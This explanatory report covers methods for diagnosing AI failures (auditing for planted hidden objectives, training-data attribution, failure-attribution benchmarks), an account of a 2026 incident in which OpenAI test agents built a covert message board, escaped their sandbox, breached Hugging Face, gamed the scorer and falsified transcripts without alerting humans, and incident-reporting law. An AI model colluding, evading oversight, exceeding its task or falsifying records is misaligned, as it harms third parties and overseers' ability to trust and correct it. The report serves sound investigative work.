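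Investigators can also check whether a system's reasoning is logically valid. *SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2026) translates each step into a formal logic program and tests whether the step could be false while everything before it is true. If it could, the program can produce a counterexample. Translation can introduce errors, so SymDiag makes two independent translations and compares them. This method can locate a false step in a long calculation, which a check of the final answer can't do. But the argument "the limit is 60 days, 47 is less than 60, so the refund is allowed" is valid even though its first premise is out of date. A system may also give a valid argument that played no part in its decision.

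### Looking inside the model

Investigators with access to the weights can examine the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. One tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network trained to rewrite these numbers as a combination of a few features drawn from a very large set. Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and guess what it represents, such as expired documents or requests for sympathy. They can then strengthen or suppress the feature and see whether the behaviour changes. As in controlled replay, a change is evidence that the feature affects the behaviour, but the feature's label is still an interpretation.

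Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic tested such methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, the program that grades answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing dozens of odd preferences that the reward model supposedly had, such as chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong. They then rewarded the model for satisfying some of these preferences, and it went on to satisfy others that they had never rewarded.

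Four teams who knew nothing about this then looked for anything worrying in the model and tried to explain it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data, and prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. This suggests that the task is much harder for outsiders, though one team's failure doesn't prove that they can't succeed.

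Researchers have since turned the game into a test for automated investigators. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), another Anthropic team reported that an AI agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, which rose to 42% when the team combined the findings of many parallel investigations. *AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, is a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of implanted behaviour, such as secretly favouring one country. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked. Some tools that worked well on their own did little to help an AI agent investigate. The agent also had more success with models that had learned their behaviour from documents than with those that had learned it from examples. This suggests that the original game may have been relatively easy, because its model was trained on documents describing its quirks.

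In all these games, somebody planted the cause, so the researchers can tell whether an investigator was right. After a real failure, nobody knows whether there is a hidden objective to find. If a team finds none, either the model has none or the team's methods were too weak.

### Tracing behaviour to training data

Training-data attribution asks which examples made a model behave as it does. In principle the test is simple: remove an example, train the model again and compare. Since a large model is far too expensive to retrain for every suspect, investigators estimate the effect. One widely studied estimate, the influence function, predicts how the learned parameters θ would change if an example z were removed from n examples:

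change in θ ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹ g(z).

Here g(z) is the gradient, which describes how the loss on the example changes with the parameters, and H describes the curvature of the total loss.

The estimate can be wrong even for a model with a single parameter. Suppose the model learns a refund limit by averaging the limits in four training texts, three of which give 30 days and one 60, so it learns 37.5 days. With the usual squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for the odd text is 37.5 − 60 = −22.5. The formula therefore predicts that removing that text would lower the limit by 22.5/4, or about 5.6 days, to 31.9. Retraining the model without it gives 30. The formula identifies the right text but underestimates its effect. In a language model, H would be a table with billions of rows and columns, so investigators have to approximate H too.

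Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to treat attribution scores, weight comparisons and readings of internal activity as indicators of a cause rather than automatic proof. Attribution scores depend on assumptions, and outsiders can rarely repeat the calculation. They are most useful for narrowing millions of training examples to a few hundred. The developer can then test those examples by repeating part of the model's training without them.

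### Asking another model to find the mistake

Agent transcripts can run to hundreds of pages, so developers would like a model to read them. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the first widely used test of this ability, a benchmark called Who&When. It contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, a method must name the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers.

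In 2025 the best results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2% in identifying the step. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, attribute part of the difficulty to missing evidence. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it read, and they judge that in at least 21% of its cases a developer couldn't reliably find the cause from such a log. They built a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records. Leaving out the agents' inputs and the description of the system nearly halved the share of failures in which the same method found the right step. Letting the method rerun the system to test possible causes helped only a little.

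A more recent paper, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), improves on these results by following information through the run. A model draws a graph of which steps used the results of earlier ones, marks suspicious steps, and traces their origins and effects. In one example, an agent retrieved a correct table of film rankings, a second agent overlooked an entry when comparing two lists, and the final answer was five films instead of six. The method traced the error to the comparison, as the human annotators had.

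| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues' benchmark, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| The same, with complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| The same, with reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When, Deng and colleagues' best result | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, Deng and colleagues' best result | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Newer models alone don't explain the progress on Who&When. The language model that Deng and colleagues used for their best result found only 17.9% of the mistaken steps when it was simply asked for the mistake after a single reading. The higher figures on Who&When Pro come from 300 text transcripts in a benchmark whose creators inserted one known error into each run. Even there, the method identified the type of error in only 41.0% of cases, so it often located an error without explaining it correctly.

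These scores also depend on what the annotators count as the decisive step. Suppose a search agent returns the old policy page, a second agent approves the refund, and a third, whose job is to check dates, lets it through. Zhang and colleagues define the decisive step as the earliest mistake that mattered, which could be the search. Chen and colleagues would blame the third agent, because the system could still have corrected itself until then. Both answers are reasonable, but a benchmark would count only one as correct.

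Some methods may score well at identifying the step that caused a failure without understanding the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* reports that a rule that always names the last step, without reading anything, was right 67% to 96% of the time in its tests. Most of these failures were omissions, in which an agent stopped too early, and by convention an omission is labeled at the point where the agent stopped. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and on those the rule did little better than chance.

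*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) scores a diagnosis by whether the fix it suggests lets the agent succeed. The agents run the back office of a simulated online shop, handling refunds, outdated policies and false claims by customers. A model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to the moment before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It also restarts the agent five times with its original action, as a placebo, to check whether the agent would have recovered anyway. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the placebo. The differences between the models were too small to establish a ranking, and five of the failures were not repaired by any model.

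A repair can work without addressing the original cause. Looking up the delivery date just before payment might prevent the wrong refund, even though the error began with the old page. A high score in this test therefore shows that a model can repair the run, which is useful to an operator but may not help the vendor work out what to fix.

A correct explanation should also predict what happens in other tasks. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test explanations. If an agent seems to have failed because it finished a calculation but didn't save the report, *ProbeAgent* creates new tasks that also require a saved file but have different data and a different subject. The same agent then tries the new tasks, and a language model judges whether it makes the same mistake. For 20 of the 119 explanations tested, the mistake recurred in at least two-thirds of the new tasks,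 with a minimum of three tasks. For another 26 it recurred less often, for 48 it didn't recur at all, and 25 had too few tasks for a verdict.

The 48 explanations that never recurred may still be correct. The cause may have been peculiar to the original task, or the mistake may be too rare to show up in a few attempts. The new tasks can also be faulty. In 1,451 rounds of building them, an AI reviewer rejected 638 candidates that had already passed automatic checks, most often because an agent could pass without doing the work. Still, only about a sixth of the tested explanations met the standard for recurring behaviour, so a plausible diagnosis of one transcript is weak evidence about how the agent generally behaves.

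### One event, three levels of confidence

Most of these methods need access that only some investigators have. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish white-box access, which includes the weights and training data, grey-box access to logs, prompts and searched documents, and black-box access to inputs and outputs alone. In their example of the fraudulent financial advice, the provider has white-box access, the firm has grey-box access and the regulator has black-box access, so confidence in their findings is high, medium and low respectively.

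The provider uses training-data attribution to link the advice to the planted examples. The firm can show that its payment checks ran as configured, which suggests that its own software wasn't the cause but doesn't establish what inside the model was. The regulator can show only a pattern of harmful advice.

The provider's high rating seems generous if it rests on attribution alone, given Dehghantanha and Homayoun's warning about such scores. It would be justified if the provider had retrained the model without the planted examples and the bad advice had disappeared. More access allows stronger tests, but the investigator still has to carry them out. The provider also has an interest in the answer, because planted data would make it look like a victim and a careless training decision would make it look negligent. Neither the firm nor the regulator can check which is true without access to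 the same evidence. An investigator should also consider that there may have been no attack, since a model that works as designed can give harmful advice.

In practice, investigators often have some kinds of access but not others. The shop may have the vendor's logs but not the instructions the vendor gave the model, while a university may have the weights of an open model but none of its training data. Each can then support only some claims about causes.

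### Do we need to know why?

Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that accuracy can matter more than explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it works, and they were right to, because trials had shown that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should demand careful tests of an AI system's results and worry less about how it reaches them. By contrast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that developers of powerful AI can't rule out dangers such as deception by observing behaviour alone, and need to be able to look inside a model before it becomes too capable.

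The refund gate supports London's view. It stops a payment of €250 whether the assistant misread a page or accepted a lie, so the shop can prevent that failure without understanding it. Being able to explain failures doesn't guarantee being able to prevent them, either. Canale and Soulis also had models monitor agents as they worked and gave them one chance to replace an action that couldn't be undone. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at diagnosing failures afterwards but the weakest of the five tested as live supervisors, gaining 14.5 points less on the same runs.

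But somebody has to choose which outcomes to check. Before the GPT-4o update was released, it did well in OpenAI's tests and users in a small trial liked it, though a few expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery. Such a test might have prevented the failure without any theory of its cause, so this case mainly shows the need for better outcome checks. The hidden objective in the auditing game is a stronger argument for looking for causes. A model whose objective is to please its grader can misbehave in ways nobody has thought to test, and someone who knows the objective can predict that misbehavior.

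Explanation therefore matters most where existing checks don't cover the next failure, but investigators should believe an explanation only as far as its predictions are correct. If the shop deletes the old policy page, the wrong refunds will probably stop. If the vendor suspects that the assistant relies on whatever its search tool returns, it can test this before a customer runs into the problem, by putting an outdated price list in the folder and checking what the assistant charges.

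## What did the investigation of the Hugging Face incident establish?

The refund on day 47 was a single wrong decision, recorded in one transcript. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts to work through, most far too long for a person to read.

### The break-in

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't intend to release. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. Some of the tasks are impossible because the vulnerability can't be used to reach the flag.

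OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. But they all installed software packages from the same internal server, and on 8 July they began using it to leave each other messages. They also found a way to reach the internet through that server. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, and the next day agents exploited flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on its servers. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. The attack ended on 13 July.

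### Signs that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the behaviour back to the spring. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note on the package server asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. Staff then came across this behaviour or its effects three times before the break-in:

| Date | What the agents did | What staff did |
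|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Reached the internet through the package server | An internal team observed message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights on the server and probed the network | After an automatic alert, responders found the message board and traced the activity to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
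| 4–7 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server and closed the flaw, and the tests resumed |

A day after the tests resumed, the agents had a new message board. The responders had repaired a flaw in a server, but the agents still tended to look for such flaws and tell each other about them. OpenAI states that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the board or its significance at the time. The 27 June responders did know about the board, but the information didn't reach the people in the company who most needed it.

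Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could, in hindsight, have led to an earlier response. It also claims that its current monitor, which reads agents' recorded reasoning, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and gives no false-alarm rate. If such alerts are frequent, staff might have dismissed this one as they did the one on 27 June.

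### How two investigations met

Hugging Face noticed the attack but didn't know who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had already reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Its staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but couldn't tell which model had produced them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

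OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. Two days later, another automatic alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same account with the outside service. OpenAI announced the connection on 21 July.

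These matches are strong evidence because they come from records that two separate companies kept. Hugging Face could see what the attackers did on its servers, and OpenAI could see what its agents had been doing, but neither could identify the incident alone. It took them a week after the attack ended to identify it.

### Six days at OpenAI

Three researchers from outside OpenAI then examined the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), answers seven agreed questions about the models involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, any concealment or cooperation,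 and whether the test itself contributed.

OpenAI set the period the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out the earlier message boards, the role of training, OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and the agents' later attacks on its own systems.

The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' recorded reasoning. The copy's 1.2 million entries were mostly fragments of files, and together they made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the research model, which the company had locked away after the incident.

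### How complete were the records?

The investigators could check the two sources against each other. If the transcripts were complete, every message on the board would also appear in a transcript, at the point where an agent wrote it. On their second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts and drew 100 random messages from the board. Fifteen of these concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could find the author of only three. OpenAI searched more closely and found six. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

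OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for traces of known steps in the break-in, which tends to miss steps nobody knows about yet. For the third visit, it instead supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board's address, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages. For 93 they found the exact action that wrote each message, for six they could identify only the agent, and for one they found neither.

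Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. The sample only just supports this, since one miss in 100 gives a 95% upper bound of 4.7% on the share of messages from agents outside the set, by the same calculation as for the refund tests. The investigators also estimate that the transcripts contain a bit over 90% of these agents' activity on the board, though given 93 exact matches in the sample, the figure could be as low as 87%. Some activity is missing because agents' virtual computers restarted and lost their recent history, and some because transcripts end too early.

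This test can't detect messages that are missing from the copy of the board. The agents also communicated in other places, for example by sharing files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the messages the agents exchanged through the package server. The investigators consider this estimate consistent with their own evidence but didn't check it carefully.

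The original plan was for a single two-day visit, but the additional transcripts changed the investigators' understanding considerably. After the second visit, they still couldn't tell how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. They had thought "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a stage in some large project, but it was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that had sent hundreds of assignments to others. They didn't work out the order in which the agents' projects developed, or discover that agents had falsified some of the records, until the third visit.

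### Reconstructing the time of each action

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover them in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking its computer's clock, and estimated the times of the actions in between. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, they would place step 120 at 14:10.

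To test this method, the investigators hid a known time and estimated it from its neighbours. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. But the tests covered only places with other known times nearby, and the investigators warn that estimates may be off by hours where known times are sparse.

The main steps of the attack are hours apart, so their order is fairly certain. It is less certain which of two agents had an idea first if the estimated times differ by only a few minutes. The outside investigators date the first command on a Hugging Face server to around 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI's report gives 16:07. This agreement is reassuring, but the two accounts aren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew partly on the investigators' work and the investigators took some technical details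 from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Records that the agents could alter

Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. They think large-scale falsification is unlikely, because they would expect to have seen some attempts in the wide gap between such tests and an alteration that leaves no trace. They also saw no messages in which agents reported making an untraceable alteration, though they didn't search for them thoroughly.

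They can't rule it out, however, because a perfectly falsified transcript would look like an ordinary one. Their search also missed some cases that they found by other means, so the 7% is probably too low. The end date of 13 July made the problem worse. By 19 July agents had gained further control of OpenAI's systems, and the company copied the message board only on 20 July. In between, agents could have changed or deleted messages, and the investigators had no transcripts from those days to check.

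OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in transcripts that OpenAI itself supplied, unless the two reports mean different logs. Wijk and colleagues didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't address the difference. A ledger the agents couldn't reach, like the one Dai and colleagues used in their tests, might have resolved it. Hugging Face's records provide such a ledger for the attack on its servers, but not for what the agents did inside OpenAI.

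### AI models as investigators

A transcript of a million tokens has about 750,000 words, which would take a person 50 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take more than 30 years of full-time work, and many of these were several times as long. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The agents used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

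These analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had given malicious code a harmless-sounding description and submitted it to a private Hugging Face repository. The analyst didn't make clear in its summary that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the submission.

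Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any lies in the analyses, but say they are not confident that they would have detected them. They checked samples by hand, which was difficult because both the messages and the analysts' reports were hard to understand. Without a better test, nobody knows how often the analysts were wrong. One such test would be to hide known cases of deception among the transcripts and count how many the analysts find. The researchers could also repeat the analysis with another company's model.

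How much this matters depends on the finding. If an analyst claims to have found the exact action that wrote a message, a person can look it up and confirm it within minutes. The 93 exact matches are therefore fairly trustworthy, even to someone who doesn't trust the analyst. But the analysts also reported that agents rarely tried to hide their actions from humans. To confirm this, a person would have to read all the material in which the analysts found no such attempts.

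### Who took part, and what they did

The evidence is strongest for the claim that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, since both companies' records support it. Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents involved to the research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, though they can't rule out a small contribution from other models.

The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. The second figure depends on the AI analysts' judgement and on a broad definition of participation, which includes preparations such as searching for exposed credentials. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, some perhaps only briefly.

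The investigators could follow the sequence of events in detail, but they don't know why a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment at about 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that something external ended the agents' runs, but they haven't identified it, so they can't say how far the agents would have got if they had continued.

### Motive

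The two reports differ on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI describes an attempt to steal solutions to the test, and Fortune (2026) also reports that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to find out how the scoring program worked.

The agents' earlier behaviour supports the second explanation. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to calculate the flags without completing the tasks. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, though OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Because they could already calculate the flags, they had little reason to steal them, but they did have a reason to find out how the scorer worked.

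The AI analysts also examined the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The analysts judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives are often hard to separate, since an agent might want another's transcript to learn about the scorer or to find solutions. Recorded reasoning can also leave out what influenced a model, as the experiments with hints showed. Curiosity about the scorer is still the more likely main motive, but OpenAI's explanation may well be right for a sizeable minority of the agents.

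The evidence that agents recognised they were exceeding their task is better, because they often wrote so unprompted. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another called the attack malicious and stayed out of it. In all the transcripts, the analysts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent alerted one.

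### What the test and the training contributed

OpenAI's figures support the idea that impossible tasks drove agents to the message board. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in OpenAI's internal tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Since the agents didn't choose their own tasks, this is fairly good evidence that the tasks affected their behaviour. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

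The instructions and surrounding software probably mattered too. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave agents the instructions and software that its customers' agents have, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. The comparison was controlled, but the result may not hold when hundreds of other agents are urging an agent to join them.

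OpenAI's claims about training have weaker support. The company reviewed reasoning recorded during the research model's training and found that cheating and attempts to break out of the assigned environment had become more common. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed about as frequent but became more serious. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward.

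Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so OpenAI's explanation is plausible. But a model also becomes more capable during training, and may simply succeed more often at things it would have attempted earlier. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to repeat part of the training without the faulty rewards, and its report describes no such experiment. Wijk and colleagues couldn't test OpenAI's explanation either, because training was outside their scope and they had no access to the model.

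### How independent was the inquiry?

OpenAI chose the period to be investigated, supplied the data and the AI analysts, commented on drafts and could remove any non-public information from the final text. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30. A company with this much influence could steer an inquiry away from its worst failures without falsifying anything.

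Wijk and colleagues respond to some of these concerns in their report. They took no payment apart from the free computing, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so. They also acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this influenced some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

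The investigators' report includes findings that are awkward for OpenAI, such as the falsified transcripts, and the company supplied much more data after the investigators pointed out the gaps. This suggests that OpenAI's influence on the text did limited damage. The narrow scope is a bigger problem. The investigators couldn't examine why the tests continued after 27 June or whether OpenAI's new safeguards would prevent another attack, so the inquiry offers no check on OpenAI's own account of either question. The company says it is still reviewing how it responded to the early signs.

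## Who must keep evidence, report failures and let others investigate?

The three outside investigators saw OpenAI's transcripts because the company gave them access. If a company doesn't volunteer its records, an inquiry depends on whether the law required anyone to keep them and whether anyone has the power to demand them. So far, such laws mainly cover systems that make important decisions about people, and the largest models.

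### Logs and incident reports in the EU

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, which include those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or act as safety components in products such as lifts. These duties would cover a recruitment agent that rejects applicants, but refund decisions aren't on the list, so they don't require the shop or its vendor to keep the assistant's logs.

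Under Article 12, such an agent must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The log has to help people identify risks and monitor the system, but the Act lists required contents only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The recruitment agent's provider has much more freedom, so its log may leave out a text that later turns out to have caused the model's mistake.

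Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. If a rejected job applicant first suspects discrimination after eight months, both companies may have lawfully deleted the logs. The applicant can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. Authorities can demand the logs from the provider, but the Act gives applicants no right to them.

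Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use. If the deployer identifies a serious incident, Article 26 requires it to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Discrimination by the recruitment agent could be such a breach.

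Under Article 73, the provider must report the incident once it has established that its system probably played a part, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two for disrupted infrastructure. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. A similar rule for the shop would have protected the old policy page from deletion.

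The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have applied since August 2025. Article 55 requires their providers to document serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. The code also calls for keeping incident documentation for at least five years. The European Commission can demand documents from these providers and obtain access to their models to evaluate them itself.

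### Reporting in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law counts four kinds of event:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises, meaning roughly an event with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage
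- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

An incident report under California's SB 53 must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. A developer can meet these requirements in one page. The law doesn't entitle the Office of Emergency Services to the transcripts behind the report, although the state's Attorney General can sue over violations.

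New York's RAISE Act follows much the same approach with a shorter deadline.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Who receives it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | National market surveillance authority | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU, models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Since August 2025 |
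| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |

The Hugging Face attack probably did not meet California's definition. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents tried to hide their cheating, but they did so during a test of hacking skill, and lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI had designed that test to provoke deception. The attack fits the EU code's category of cybersecurity breaches much better.

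All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident or its own part in it, so a failure it hasn't noticed doesn't trigger them. OpenAI, for example, didn't recognise its own agents' attack until a week after it had ended. A reporting deadline helps only where somebody is also required to monitor the system.

A developer can also obey the law without giving outsiders the access they need to check its claims. *Position* (2026), a paper on safety claims that behavioural tests can't verify, rates legal requirements by whether an independent verifier with the available access could reproduce the developer's claims. Green means the verifier could do so routinely, amber means only partly, and red means verifiers don't currently have the necessary access at scale. SB 53 is red, because the developer runs the evaluations and outsiders review only documents. Singapore's AI Verify toolkit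 falls between green and amber. Outsiders can use it to check a system's robustness to specified inputs, but not whether the system has a hidden objective. The ratings are the paper's own judgements of whether claims can be checked, not whether they are true.

### When the evidence is missing

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Suppose an AI-controlled heater overheats and ruins a tenant's furniture. The tenant normally has to prove that the heater was defective, that the furniture was damaged and that the defect caused the damage. Only the manufacturer has the software and the logs, so the directive helps the tenant in several ways:

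1. If the tenant presents enough to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the heater was defective.
3. The court also presumes a defect if the heater obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
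4. If the case is so technical that the tenant still faces excessive difficulty, it's enough to show that a defect, or its causal role, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption, for example by showing that the tenant had covered the heater with a blanket.

A manufacturer can't disclose a log it never kept, which might encourage manufacturers to keep none. The directive's recitals, the explanatory part before the articles, partly address this. Under them, a product that lacks legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule, so the court presumes a defect. Where no law requires logging, the tenant has to rely on the other presumptions. Postponing the AI Act's duties therefore also delays some of the directive's effect.

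The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. If the refund assistant wrongly refuses a customer €84, the customer has to rely on contract and consumer law, and may still have to prove when the parcel arrived.

US federal courts are more lenient about lost data. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party has to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records once it should expect a lawsuit. If it doesn't, and the lost records can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm to the other side. But the court may presume that the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A vendor that routinely deletes transcripts after 30 days, before anyone has complained, will usually face no penalty.

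On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer-access law (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The group wants an injunction against unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that negligence and product-liability law may already apply to such incidents. Criminal law fits less well because it usually requires proof of human intent. Ohm suggested considering strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure.

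### The aviation model

Large airliners carry recorders built to survive a crash, and the flight data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours of data. After an accident in the United States, the operator must preserve the recorders and the wreckage until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody or releases them. Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s, so the board can criticise the aviation regulator as well as the airline and the manufacturer. Under international rules, an investigation aims to prevent accidents and does not assign blame. US law also bars the board's conclusions about an accident from lawsuits for damages, though lawyers can gather their own evidence.

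Aviation also collects reports of minor events. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends EU Regulation 376/2014 as a model for the AI Act's incident reports. The regulation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, requires identifying details to be removed, and protects people who report honest mistakes. This "just culture" doesn't protect wilful misconduct or gross negligence.

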